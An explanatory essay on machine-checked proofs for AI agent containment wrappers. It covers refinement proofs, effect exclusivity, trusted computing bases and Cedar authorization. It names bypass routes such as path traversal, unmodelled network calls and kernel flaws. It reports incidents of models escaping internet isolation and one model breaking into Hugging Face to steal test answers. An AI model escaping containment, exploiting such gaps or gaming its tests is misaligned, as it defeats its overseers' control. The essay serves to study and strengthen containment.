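# Proofs about AI containment wrappers and the unverified premises about the world they depend on

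## What does a proof about a containment wrapper establish?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The agent may delete a file, send an email, run a command or pay a refund. A containment wrapper is software around an agent that decides which of its actions take effect. In 2026 several research groups published wrappers that come with machine-checked proofs. This approach is attractive because nobody can yet prove that a large language model will behave well, but a wrapper is ordinary software, which people have been proving things about for more than fifty years.

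Wrappers come in three kinds. A monitor watches a system while it runs and blocks or replaces actions that break a rule. A shop might put one between its customer-service agent and its order database to block refunds the customer hasn't confirmed. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and devices a program can reach. A programmer might run a coding agent in one that holds a copy of a single project folder and has no internet connection. An authorization layer permits or denies each request by applying written policies to facts about the requester, the action and the target. An office might use one to let an assistant agent open the salary file only if the agent's user works in payroll. Real systems mix these kinds. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that type commands at a terminal. The monitor runs each command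 in a sandbox, then keeps or discards the results according to a policy.

### What a proof about software is

Programmers mostly gain confidence in a program by testing it, which shows how it behaved on the inputs they tried. Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a mathematical model of a system satisfies a precise statement, called a specification. The proof covers every input the model allows.

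Take a guard that lets an agent delete only files marked "temporary". The whole program is one rule:

```
when the agent asks to delete file f:
    if the mark on f is "temporary", pass the request to the disk
    otherwise, refuse
```

The specification is that the guard passes on a request to delete a file only if the file's mark reads "temporary". The proof has two cases. If the mark reads "temporary", the guard passes the request on, which the specification allows. If it does not, the guard refuses the request and nothing reaches the disk. These are the only possible cases, so the specification holds for every file, not just the ten thousand a tester might try. Proofs about real programs are far longer, because those programs have loops, histories and thousands of branches, but they are built from steps of this sort, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step.

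Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, carried this out for a monitor that checks each action of an agent before it runs. They write policies in Lean 4, a language in which the same text can run as a program and serve as the subject of a proof. A policy contains permits, requirements and forbids, and the monitor decides by the formula

allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no error occurred)

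where only the rules that apply to the action count. The theorem is that whenever the monitor returns "allow", under any policy and after any history of earlier actions, the action satisfies this formula under a separately defined meaning of the rules. Sankar and colleagues also ran a trial on customer-service tasks with five language models. Without the monitor the agents executed at least 33 actions that the policy forbade, and with it they executed none. The trial agrees with the theorem, but the theorem reaches further, since it does not depend on which model proposes the action.

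Some specifications require more than a rule about single actions. One such specification is noninterference, the property that inputs of one class, such as secret or untrusted data, cannot affect outputs of another. To satisfy it, a wrapper would have to ensure that changing the contents of a secret file does not change what the agent sends over the network.

Every such proof depends on a trusted computing base, which is all the unproved hardware, software and specifications that must be right for the proof to apply. For Tether, Sistla and colleagues list the core of the operating system, the tool that records each program's requests to it, the driver for the temporary copy of the file system, the network proxy, the code that infers what a command did, and Lean's own checker, compiler and runtime. Part of this is interface code (some papers call it a shim), the unverified code that connects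 verified code to the operating system, network or tools. The language model is not on the list. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) treat the model as a source of arbitrary actions and prove that their wrapper keeps to its policy whatever action comes next, so the proof needs no premise about the model's training or goals.

### World, specification and requirement

The proof about the file guard concerns marks. The owner of the disk does not care about marks; she cares about the files she still needs. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve, has a scheme for this gap, which Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). It has three groups of statements:

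- R, the requirement: what the customer wants to be true of the world.
- S, the specification: how the machine must behave at its border with the world, in terms only of things that the machine shares with the world.
- W, world knowledge: what is true of the world whatever the machine does.

The engineer's aim is then

W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from W and S by logic alone. The letters differ between papers: Zave and Jackson wrote K for domain knowledge, and Jackson wrote E for environment elsewhere.

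S alone cannot guarantee that a requirement is met. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the floor, but the control program has no access to the car's height. It can switch the motor and read a sensor. The program relies on the sensor coming on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and on the car rising another 8 inches after the motor stops. It cuts the motor when the sensor comes on, and the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears until the car travels 10 inches after the motor stops, the same program still meets its specification but leaves the car 1.75 inches too high. The 8-inch figure is part of what control engineers call a plant model, the mathematical description of the physical system that a controller or monitor acts on.

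Zave and Jackson also set five conditions for the job to be finished, which Jureta (2015) reproduces in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*. Two require proofs that W and S entail R and that W and S do not contradict each other. The second proof is needed because anything follows from a contradiction, so if W and S were inconsistent, every requirement would be provable. A third condition restricts the form of S. The other two are much less strict, requiring only that the customer accept R and that somebody has "checked informally" that W is true.

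A proof about a program establishes S, and usually that is all it establishes. For the file guard the scheme looks like this:

- R: the agent never deletes a file that somebody still needs.
- S: the guard passes on a request to delete a file only if the file's mark reads "temporary".
- W: every deletion by the agent goes through the guard, and nobody needs a file marked "temporary".

Suppose the agent deletes a file. The safety claim (R) is that nobody needs that file, and the argument for it has three steps. The request went through the guard (W), so the file was marked "temporary" (S), so nobody needs it (W). The proof about the guard establishes only the second step. The other two are premises about the world, which are statements about the wrapper's surroundings that the safety claim needs and the proof does not establish.

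Moon and Varshney use the term "effect exclusivity" for the premise that every outside effect open to the agent passes through the verified wrapper, leaving no way around it. The other premise concerns labels, which indicate how secret, trusted or important data or an asset is. Whether a label can be relied on depends largely on provenance, meaning where a piece of data or software came from and what has influenced it since.

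Suppose a student saves the only copy of her interview recordings in a folder where a clean-up script marks everything "temporary" overnight. The next day she asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent requests the deletion of the largest files, the guard allows it because each is marked "temporary", and the recordings are deleted. The guard's code has no bug and its proof is still valid, but the assumption that nobody needs a file marked "temporary" was false. More proof work on the guard could not have exposed this, because neither its code nor its specification covers whether anyone needs a file.

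Published wrappers have the same structure. In Tether, the user writes rules that attach sensitivity labels to file paths, and any file that matches no rule gets a default label. In one example from Sistla and colleagues, a company's inventory starts as "Sensitive" and all other files start as "Public". The monitor tracks the data, so if the agent copies the inventory into a report, the report becomes sensitive too, and the monitor blocks its upload. But if another copy of the inventory already existed under a name that the rules didn't cover, it would start as "Public", and the policy would let the agent upload it.

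Careful design helps with missing labels. Sankar and colleagues built their monitor to refuse whenever a fact it needs is absent or malformed. Of the 1,702 actions it stopped in the customer-service trial, 72 were stopped because of faults in the code that gathers these facts. But a label that is well formed and wrong raises no error, so the guard acts on it.

### Four sources of failure

When a system with a verified part fails, the fault can lie in four places. The file guard gives an example of each.

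| Source of failure | In the file guard | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code breaks its specification | The guard passes on a request for a file marked "keep", which the proof was supposed to rule out | The code, and the proof that missed the error |
| The specification misses the intention | The agent overwrites a needed file with blanks, and the rule covers only deletion | The specification |
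| Faulty proof tools or interface code | The code that fetches marks drops the folder name, so the guard checks one "notes.txt" and the disk deletes another | The tool or the interface code |
| False premise about the world | The clean-up script has marked the recordings "temporary" | The marks, or the reliance on them |

Verified code should never break its specification if the proof is complete and the tools are sound. It can break its specification if the proof has a hole. Lean, for instance, lets an author leave a step unproved with the placeholder "sorry", and Sankar and colleagues run a script that rejects any of their published theorems that depends on one. If the proof has no hole, the likely cause is the checker or the compiler, and the failure is classed as a tool fault. Whether a failure is attributed to the proof or to the tools therefore depends partly on how far somebody traced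 it.

It is harder to rule out a policy that fails to match what its writers intended, because the intention usually exists only in ordinary language. Sankar and colleagues used a language model to draft policies from each business's written rules, then corrected them by hand. They covered only rules that can be enforced by checking actions, and they state that the proofs do not catch errors in translating the rules into policies. Interface code is also a weak point, because the theorem uses the facts it supplies as premises. If Tether's inference code does not account for one way of copying a file, the monitor gives the copy too low a label and may permit an upload that the policy forbids.

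The hardest distinction to draw is between a bad specification and a false premise. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a handbrake controller that releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the premise that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioning also speeds up the engine. One can call the premise false, or one can say that the specification should have read "release when the engine speeds up and the air conditioning is off", which is one of the repairs van Lamsweerde proposes. Jackson classes both kinds of fault as errors in requirements and distinguishes them only from programming errors. To count them separately, one can check the premises as they were written down. If any was false, the failure counts as a false premise. If all were true and the requirement still failed, the specification was too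 weak. If nobody wrote the premises down, the person counting has to guess.

Interface code and premises about the world also overlap. The proof depends on the premise that the marks reach the guard unchanged, but an engineer has to maintain the software that carries them there. Jackson notes that the line between machine and environment is relative, since the developers of an operating system treat the programs that run on it as part of the environment.

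One audit turned up several of these sources at once. In the customer-service trial, Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge whether the agents had broken the written rules. It flagged 88 episodes in which the monitor, set to explain its refusals, had allowed every executed action. Some flags were the judge's mistakes. Others pointed to written rules missing from the formal policy, which made the specification incomplete. Others came from false records of customer consent, produced by a separate model that stood in for a confirmation screen. Those could be classed under interface code or false premises, depending on whether the confirmation screen counts as part of the system.

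### Proofs about models, claims about the world

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, give the general reason why a system can fail disastrously despite a sound proof. A proof deduces a statement about a model from axioms and rules, so no observation can refute it if it is sound. "This system is secure" is an empirical claim about actual machines and attackers, and it rests on observation. If an attacker breaks into a verified system by physically disturbing its memory chips, the theorem is still true of the model, but the model does not describe the machine.

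Murray and van Oorschot found a mismatch between a formal model of a family of ARM processors and the manufacturer's manual. The manual leaves some results "UNKNOWN" and warns that such a value can vary from moment to moment, but the model represents it by one fixed constant. One could therefore almost certainly prove in the model that a given instruction always returns the same unknown value, which nobody should believe of a real chip. Murray and van Oorschot judge the mismatch harmless for the isolation properties that the model's users set out to prove, but whether a model is accurate enough depends on the property in question. Finding the mismatch required closely reading about 7,000 lines of definitions.

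The best answer in their paper to what a proof is worth comes from earlier work by Cormac Herley and van Oorschot, who wrote that a formal guarantee "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions". Gerwin Klein had made the same point in 2009 about seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, saying that its proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation". Similarly, a reviewer who accepts the proof about the file guard can stop reading the guard and spend the time finding out who sets the marks. The premises of a proof at least might be true, whereas testing gives assurance only on the assumption that the program in use never enters a state that the tests did not visit, which is almost certainly false for any sizeable program.

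The answer works only if the premises are written down and somebody checks them. Murray and van Oorschot doubt both conditions. They compare lists of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, and add that many assumptions are never listed because they are built into the model. Reading a proof's claims is slow even for specialists. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told them that he needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. Few people outside certification laboratories have a reason to check the premises.

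Some recent work on AI agents does better at writing down its premises. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) separates what Lean has checked from the assumptions needed to apply a result to a running system. *L3M* (2026), which presents a software framework for running agents, describes each of its theorems as "a fact about a check" and names what else has to hold. Its theorem about permitted file paths, for example, also needs the file system to resolve those paths as expected. The file guard needs this premise too, but the two-part W given for it above omitted it.

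Murray and van Oorschot sort assumptions by who can act on them. Some are constraints on deployment, which the operator can enforce, for example by switching off every other way the agent could delete files. Some concern the attacker's powers, such as the assumption that the agent cannot rewrite marks. Others are hypotheses about the surroundings that no setting controls, such as the assumption that the disk returns marks as it stored them. The premise that people mark their files correctly fits none of these categories well. Van Lamsweerde calls it an expectation, a demand on people or devices that the machine cannot enforce, and suggests written procedures for people to follow.

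Murray and van Oorschot expect a proof to keep some of its value when one premise out of a long list fails, but they know of no way to measure how much. For the file guard, it depends on which premise fails. If the clean-up script has mismarked one folder, the guard still protects correctly marked files everywhere else. If the agent can write marks itself, the guard protects nothing, because the agent can mark any file "temporary" and then delete it.

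## What does a verified AI agent framework still take on trust?

The file guard is no use if the agent has a second way to delete files. An agent framework, the software that calls a language model, reads its output and carries out the action specified there, has the same limitation. In May 2026 Moon and Varshney published what is, to their knowledge, the first deductive formal verification of such a framework. Their proof covers every action the model could output, but it covers everything the agent can do only if the machine running the framework gives the agent no other way to act.

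They verified PocketFlow, an open-source framework about 100 lines long. A developer builds an agent in PocketFlow as a graph. Each node does one job, such as calling a language model or reading a file, and each arrow between nodes carries the name of an action. When a node returns an action, PocketFlow follows the arrow with that name to the next node. This cycle is the dispatch loop, and larger frameworks such as LangChain have one too. The verified version accepts four types of action and enforces three rules:

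- The agent may read a file only if its path lies under a chosen workspace folder.
- The agent may call a tool only if the tool is on an allowlist.
- The agent may take only a fixed number of steps.

### An oracle that can return anything

Most evidence about the safety of an AI system comes from testing the model or inspecting its internals, and it may no longer apply once the model changes. Moon and Varshney avoid this problem by replacing the model with an oracle, a component that the proof assumes nothing about except the type of value it returns. The type is a fixed list of the forms an action can take. If the forms are "read the file at this path" and "call the tool with this name", the oracle may request any path and any tool, in any order and for any reason. The program verification term for leaving a value unconstrained in this way is "havoc".

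The oracle can request to read a file outside the workspace, and the framework must then refuse. But if there is no "delete" action and no deletion tool on the allowlist, no value of the type expresses a deletion, so the oracle cannot request one directly.

This approach can only prove rules about actions, their arguments, the framework's state and the outside effects included in the model of the framework. It can't prove a rule that the agent's answers must be true, because applying that rule would require someone to interpret the answers.

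### The proof, step by step

The proof describes the framework as a labelled transition system. This consists of a set of states, a starting state and a set of steps from one state to another, each with a label. Here the label has two parts, the action *a* that the oracle returned and the event *e* that followed:

s —a/e→ s′

An event represents something that happens at the framework's boundary with the outside, such as a file read. A refusal is also an event, called a stutter. The system therefore has a step for every action in every state, and the model covers anything the oracle can return.

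One such system, T_M, is abstract and briefly describes what the framework should do. The other, T_I, is concrete and follows the framework's actual operation. Each has a policy, Π_M or Π_I, a condition that is true or false of a single step, given the state before, the action, the event and the state after.

For example, suppose the limit on steps is two. The abstract system keeps a counter *n*. When the oracle returns "step" and *n* is below two, the system emits a step event and adds one to *n*. Otherwise it stutters. The concrete system instead keeps a list of past steps, *h*, and adds an entry if the list has fewer than two. To compare the systems, the verifier needs a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events. Here R holds when *n* equals the length of *h*, and Q holds when the two events have the same name.

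The proof then has to establish three conditions, which together say that the concrete system refines the abstract one.

**R1, the start.** The two starting states stand in the relation R. In the example, *n* is zero and *h* is empty.

**R2, each step.** If two states are related by R, then for every step the concrete system can take, the abstract system must have a step on the same action, with a matching event, that leaves the two systems in states related by R. In the example, if *h* has one entry and *n* is one, the action "step" leaves *h* with two entries and *n* equal to two.

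**R3** concerns the policy. For any pair of steps matched in this way, if the abstract step obeys Π_M, the concrete step obeys Π_I. In the example, both policies forbid a step event once the limit is reached, and they do so at the same moments because *n* equals the length of *h*.

R2 is meant to catch programming errors. Suppose the concrete program adds an entry when the list has at most two entries, when it should do so only when there are fewer than two. If the list already has two entries, the program emits a third step event, but the abstract system can only stutter. Those events do not match, so R2 is false and the proof fails.

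Theorem 3.2 of the paper assumes R1 to R3 and that the abstract system obeys Π_M at every step for every possible sequence of actions. It follows that the concrete system obeys Π_I at every step under any oracle. The proof is by induction on the steps of the concrete run that an arbitrary oracle produces. By R1, the two systems start in matching states. If they match after some number of steps, then by R2 the next concrete step has a corresponding abstract step, after which they match again. This gives an abstract run with exactly the same actions as the concrete run. The abstract run obeys Π_M by assumption, so by R3 the concrete run obeys Π_I at every step.

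In the example, an oracle that keeps returning "step" gives these runs:

| Oracle returns | Entries in h | Counter n | Event in both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| step | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | step |
| step | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 | step |
| step | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | stutter |

Every request after the third has the same result as the third. The induction does not depend on why the oracle chose its actions. Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, in the style of IronFleet, an earlier project on verified distributed systems.

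The theorem concerns safety only. A framework that refused everything would satisfy it.

### From events to effects

The argument so far concerns events, which are objects in a mathematical model. Corollary 3.3 extends the result to the deployed system by assuming effect exclusivity, which the file guard also needed. The premise is that each externally visible effect of the running system has an event in the concrete model that represents it. If the premise holds, each of those effects obeys Π_I.

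Dafny does not prove the "if", and it could not do so from the framework's source. Whether the premise is true depends on which libraries the Python process has loaded, which files and network addresses its account can reach, and what other programs do with its output. It could be true at one company and false at another running an identical copy of the verified code. Somebody has to check it by examining the installation, and a later change can make it false. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points to the same gap between proofs and the real world as Murray and van Oorschot did. That objection applies to the corollary but not to Theorem 3.2.

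Ordinary use of PocketFlow shows how easily the premise could fail. In its developers' guide, each node has a "prep" step that reads from a shared store, an "exec" step that does the work, and a "post" step that writes the result back. In the guide's example, "exec" calls a utility function that turns text into numbers. PocketFlow's *Chapter 2*, a tutorial on nodes, describes automatic retries for when "exec" fails, for instance because of a network error while calling a language model. So "exec" is plain Python code that may contact outside services directly. PocketFlow controls which node runs next, but it does not intercept that code's network calls.

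Suppose a developer adds a node that sends text to a translation website. The agent can now send data out through that node, but no event in the model represents this. Dafny would still accept the old proof because the dispatch loop has not changed. To keep the premise true, the developer would have to route the translation request through the typed actions or cut the node off from the network.

An event must also represent its effect accurately. The published proof requires that each recorded read path "starts with" the workspace folder's path. If this check compares plain text, "/work/../private/pay.txt" passes because it starts with "/work". But an operating system usually takes ".." to mean "go up one folder", so it would open the payroll file in "/private". The read would be permitted in the model even though it actually happened outside the workspace. Resolving the path before the check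 would prevent this, but the code that resolves it would also have to be trusted.

Even people with good reason to isolate AI models properly have failed to do so. OpenAI reported in 2026 that Irregular, an outside firm that tests its models' hacking skills, had meant to run some tests without internet access, but a misconfiguration let the models reach the public internet without having to break anything. In a more serious case in July 2026, models in an internal evaluation circumvented the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, recounts that a model then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and stole the answers to its test.

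In both incidents, the people in charge believed there was no route to the internet, but there was one. This bears on how much confidence the condition in Theorem 3.2 deserves. The incidents are not counterexamples to the theorem, because neither report describes a verified wrapper.

### A rule about an empty list

The other weak point is the specification. Writing the two transition systems, the policies and the relations takes expertise, and Moon and Varshney gave most of this work to language models. Their seven-phase pipeline turns an agent's code into a Dafny proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. When a check failed, the pipeline sent the proof back for repair.

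A language model that can see the code might write a specification that merely redescribes it, and such a specification is true of any code, safe or not. To prevent this, the pipeline has an information barrier. The step that writes the safety property sees a description of the interface and a template for the property, but not the implementation. Each specification then has to pass three quality gates:

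1. Dafny can parse it and check its types within thirty seconds.
2. A gutted version of the proof fails. The pipeline empties the bodies of the lemmas and strips the invariant, the statement that each step has to preserve, down to a bare condition of well-formedness. If Dafny still accepts the result, the specification demands too little.
3. A sabotaged version fails. A language model inserts a plausible modelling error into the proof, and Dafny has to reject it.

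The trial covered two agents in four runs, comparing the pipeline with and without the barrier. One agent read files, and the other retrieved documents and answered questions from them. Every path through the dispatch loop passed all three gates, and Dafny proved everything it had to in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Checking therefore took very little time, and most of the effort went into writing the material to be checked.

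One of those successes was hollow. The document agent keeps a list of the documents it has read, and it may add a document only if the document is on an approved list. The template had fields for tool calls and allowed tools but none for documents, so with the barrier in place, the language model wrote the document rule as if each document were a tool call. The resulting property used the wrong names but did restrict which documents the agent could read.

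Without the barrier, the language model could see that documents and tool calls were separate things in the code. It left the list of tool calls unchanged at every step. The safety property was still "every recorded tool call is on the allowlist", or in symbols

∀ c ∈ tool_calls : c ∈ allowed_tools

Because the list was always empty, this was vacuously true, meaning it held only because there were no items to check. No rule governed which documents the agent could read. Dafny still accepted the proof, and the specification passed the second gate, which was meant to catch vacuity.

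The proof passed because the gates damage the invariant and the lemmas and check that the proof then breaks. It did break, because it depended on them, but the gates don't check whether each safety rule has anything to apply to. Moon and Varshney report the failure themselves and propose also checking that, for every safety rule, the system can reach a state in which the list the rule governs is not empty. That check would have caught this case, but it would not catch a rule that covers one tool call and misses ten others.

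The failure occurred in the comparison runs, with the barrier removed, not in the standard pipeline. But the barrier was not designed to prevent this failure, and seems to have done so because a language model that could not see the code had to use the fields it had. Someone reading the successful specification would also need to know that "tool call" meant "document".

### The trusted base, item by item

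After the proof, these are the things that still have to be right:

| Item | Kind | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The policy Π_I | Specification | The framework permits something its owner would have forbidden |
| The relations R and Q between states and between events | Specification | The proof matches steps that do not correspond |
| Effect exclusivity | Fact about the deployment | The agent acts by a route that the proof does not cover |
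| The parser that turns the model's text into an action | Code | The framework carries out a different action from the one the model chose |
| The shim and the action provider, which pass the action to the verified loop | Code | The loop receives the wrong action, or a value that is not an action at all |
| The Dafny verifier | Code | Dafny accepts a false proof |
| The Dafny compiler, which translates the verified program into Python | Code | The Python program behaves differently from the program in the proof |

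The policy can hold even if the parser makes mistakes, as long as the parser has no effects of its own. If it misreads "read the sales file" as "read the staff file", the loop still applies the policy to the parsed action, so the agent may take the wrong action, but only one the policy permits. But if a developer used Python's "eval" function to interpret the model's text, the text could run as a program before the verified loop checked any action. This bug in the code would make the premise of effect exclusivity false.

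Safety also depends on the workspace folder, the allowlist and the step limit. These settings are constants in the proof, which holds for any values of them. If an operator sets the workspace to the top folder of the disk, the proof is still valid, but the agent can read everything on the disk. Moon and Varshney do not list the settings separately. The settings could be counted as part of the policy, but it seems more useful to count them as facts about the deployment, because they can differ between two installations of the same verified program.

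They name three ways a deployed system can fail: a refinement proof that fails, which Dafny reports; an effect that bypasses the modelled events; and a policy that does not capture what its owner intended. A bug in the Dafny compiler does not fit neatly into any of them, although the compiler is in their trusted base. To check the compiler, they fed the compiled Python a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is decent evidence that the compiler preserved the three rules, but it does not support effect exclusivity, because an effect that bypasses the loop would not appear in the loop's records.

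The concrete model also leaves out timing, hardware behaviour and concurrency (several parts of a program running at once). Theorem 3.2 is about this model, and no formal proof connects the model to the running Python in those respects.

### Does the guarantee weaken as agents become more capable?

Moon and Varshney describe their guarantee as "invariant to model capability over the modeled typed action boundary". The notice for Moon's seminar on their paper lists superintelligent and adversarial systems among those the proof applies to. This is correct as a statement about the theorem, because the oracle already includes the cleverest possible sequence of actions and a more capable model adds no new case.

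However, the theorem guarantees that every outside effect obeys the policy only if its premises hold, and it can remain true while those premises become less likely to hold. The paper responds that the remaining condition, that the running system matches the formal specification, is a property of deterministic code and does not weaken as models improve.

Whether that is right depends on what "accessible" means in the definition of effect exclusivity, which requires that the running system expose no "agent-accessible" effect except through the verified loop. If it means accessible to any possible agent, the premise is a fixed fact about the machine and doesn't depend on capability. The premise is then very demanding, because one exploitable flaw within the agent's reach makes it false, even if no existing agent could find the flaw. If it means accessible to the agent actually running, the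 premise is easier to satisfy, but it can be true for one model and false for its successor on the same machine. The paper's argument requires the first meaning, while the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far gives an operator evidence for the premise only in the second sense.

A little arithmetic shows the size of the effect. Suppose a deployment has *k* routes that the model of the framework omits, and the agent has probability *p* of finding and using each of them, independently of the others. The chance that it uses none is

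(1 − p)^k

With ten routes and *p* at 1%, this is about 90%. If a better model raises *p* to 10%, it falls to about 35%, even with the same framework and proof. With two routes and *p* at 10%, it is 81%. These numbers are invented, and real routes are not independent, but the example shows the effect of model capability, which changes *p*, separately from that of the number of routes, which engineers can change.

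Some evidence suggests that *p* does rise. ExploitGym, a benchmark from May 2026, gives AI agents reports of 898 real vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, and tests whether they can turn them into working attacks. In the results Willison quotes, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 on 54 (6%). The other combinations of model and agent software managed fewer than 15 each. Newer models did not always do better, as Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than Claude Opus 4.6. Because the benchmark gives agents known vulnerabilities, it measures how well they exploit flaws more than how well they find them. Still, a machine with a flaw that most of these agents could not exploit would have been at greater risk from the best two.

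Capability can matter inside the policy as well. An agent that may read any workspace file and write a report to its user could persuade the user to do something that no tool on the allowlist does. If the formal model counts the report as a permitted event, effect exclusivity still holds and the agent has broken no rule. Moon and Varshney place deception and manipulation outside their scope and say that other methods have to deal with them. That limit is fair, but a more persuasive agent would be able to get users to do more without breaking the policy.

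Their reply to the general worry is that a gap between the specification and the running system leaves an audit trail, and engineers can repair the gap. This is an advantage over a flaw in a model's goals, which may be impossible to locate. It helps most if engineers find the gap before it is exploited, because they can't undo the leak of a secret. Better models could help them search, though Willison argues that unequal access to the strongest models is hurting defenders' ability to secure software. OpenAI concluded from its own incidents that the security around models has to improve as the models do.

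### Narrow interfaces, and a sandbox beneath

Moon and Varshney advise giving the agent as few kinds of action as possible: "An agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it." This shortens the list of permitted effects and also limits where an omitted route can start. An agent that can influence the machine only through a file path has few such starting points. It cannot use most operating system flaws, because it cannot run the code that would exploit them. On the stricter meaning of "accessible", a narrow interface is what gives effect exclusivity a realistic chance of being true.

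Many working agents have the opposite design. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reproduces the main loop of Mini-SWE-Agent, the simplest of them. The loop passes each action the model produces to "subprocess.run", a Python function that starts another program. One could verify a wrapper around this loop, but its action type would have a single form, "run this command". A command can read files, delete them or open network connections, so a rule about workspace paths would require a model of everything a command can do. Moon and Varshney write that in this case the guarantee "collapses" onto the command line.

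An agent's narrowness therefore depends on the range of effects behind each action type more than on the number of types. *AnyAct* (2026), on agents that operate desktop software, describes a catalogue of tools for seven programs, including a spreadsheet, an email client and an image editor. It has 42 tools for writing and 20 for reading, plus others for creating, transforming or exporting. A proof for such an agent would have many more cases than one for PocketFlow's four action types, but that may be manageable, given how quickly Dafny checked each path. Establishing what each tool does would be harder, because even the simplest tools in the catalogue may carry out several lower-level operations, and *AnyAct* notes that a general dispatch tool can support a wide range of behaviour. Until someone had done that, a tool's name on an allowlist would provide little assurance.

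Limiting an agent to a short list of actions also makes it less useful. A coding agent needs to run the code it writes, and a list of four actions can't replace a command line for that. A short list may be enough for an agent that handles refunds or searches documents.

Moon and Varshney recommend handling the remaining routes by putting a sandbox beneath the framework and reviewing the small amount of code that passes actions to the framework. In the translation example, a sandbox without network access would stop the new node from sending anything, even though the verified loop did not account for it. An escape would then require both an omitted route in the framework and a hole in the sandbox.

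Two layers multiply the difficulty of escape only if they fail for different reasons. If a framework and a sandbox run on the same operating-system kernel, one kernel flaw can defeat both, and the paper lists kernel vulnerabilities and hardware faults among the things its theorem does not cover. Its bibliography includes Copy Fail, a Linux flaw disclosed in April 2026. The discoverers said 732 bytes of code could exploit it to gain full control of every major distribution. An agent that ran this code inside a sandbox relying on the flawed kernel could have got past both layers at once. A block on a separate network device can still hold after an agent has taken over the machine it runs on. After the July incident, OpenAI planned network and access protections across its whole research infrastructure, as well as tighter confinement of the programs.

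## What happens when an authorization layer is given wrong facts about an asset or a request?

Even if every action an agent takes passes through the wrapper, the wrapper's decisions still depend on facts that it often cannot check, such as who is asking, how old an order is or whether an email is confidential. Amazon's authorization layer for agents is a useful example because its developers have proved a good deal about its policy language and its documentation explains where each fact comes from.

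### How Cedar decides a request

Cedar is an open-source language for authorization policies, developed by Amazon Web Services (AWS). An application sends the Cedar engine a request with four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource (what the action is aimed at) and the context (other details, such as an amount of money). The application also supplies data about these things, including their attributes and the groups they belong to. Each policy either permits or forbids, and the engine decides by the formula

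allow ⇔ (at least one permit is satisfied) ∧ (no forbid is satisfied)

The engine therefore denies a request that satisfies no policy, and a single forbid outweighs any number of permits.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) uses a small application for sharing to-do lists as an example. One of its policies permits users to do anything with a list they own. When somebody asks to edit a list, the authorization engine compares that person with the list's "owner" attribute. If the application has attached the wrong owner to the list, the engine applies the policy correctly but permits the wrong person to edit it.

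AgentCore is AWS's service for running AI agents, and its gateway relays the agents' tool calls to the tools. AgentCore Policy, which puts Cedar in that gateway, became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Policy Overview* traces a call through it:

1. The gateway receives the tool call together with a signed token that identifies the user.
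2. The gateway builds a Cedar request. The principal is the user identified in the token, with the token's other claims attached as tags. The action is the name of the tool, the resource is the gateway itself, and the context holds the arguments of the call.
3. Cedar evaluates the policies, and the gateway passes the call to the tool only if the decision is "allow".

In AWS's example, a user called "refund-agent" requests a refund of $450 on order 12345. The policy permits this user to make refunds under $500, so the engine allows the call. Operators can run the engine in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them. The engine doesn't check calls that bypass the gateway, so effect exclusivity is a premise here too.

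### What the proofs and tests cover

Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved seven properties of it:

- If any forbid is satisfied, the decision is "deny".
- If no permit is satisfied, the decision is "deny".
- If the decision is "allow", some permit was satisfied.
- The order of the policies, and any duplicates among them, make no difference.
- The engine can skip policies that are irrelevant to a request without changing the decision.
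- A policy that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as an attempt to test whether one user is "less than" another, as long as the request fits the declared schema.
- Every evaluation comes to an end.

These theorems are about the Lean model, which has 1,673 lines. The engine that customers run is a separate Rust program about nine times as long, and no proof shows that the two behave the same. The developers check this by differential testing, in which a test program generates millions of random policies, data sets and requests, runs them through both versions, and reports any difference in their results.

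Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, one of which made it run forever on certain inputs. Differential testing and random tests of the Rust code on its own found 21 more. In one case, the Rust code accepted internet addresses written with octal numbers and the model did not. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that this testing missed. The most worrying is a mistake in the Rust version of "in", the operator that checks whether somebody belongs to a group. The rule about interns depends on that operator, and the random inputs never triggered the bug. The developers have fixed all of these bugs, but the deployed engine has still only been tested extensively against a proved model, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

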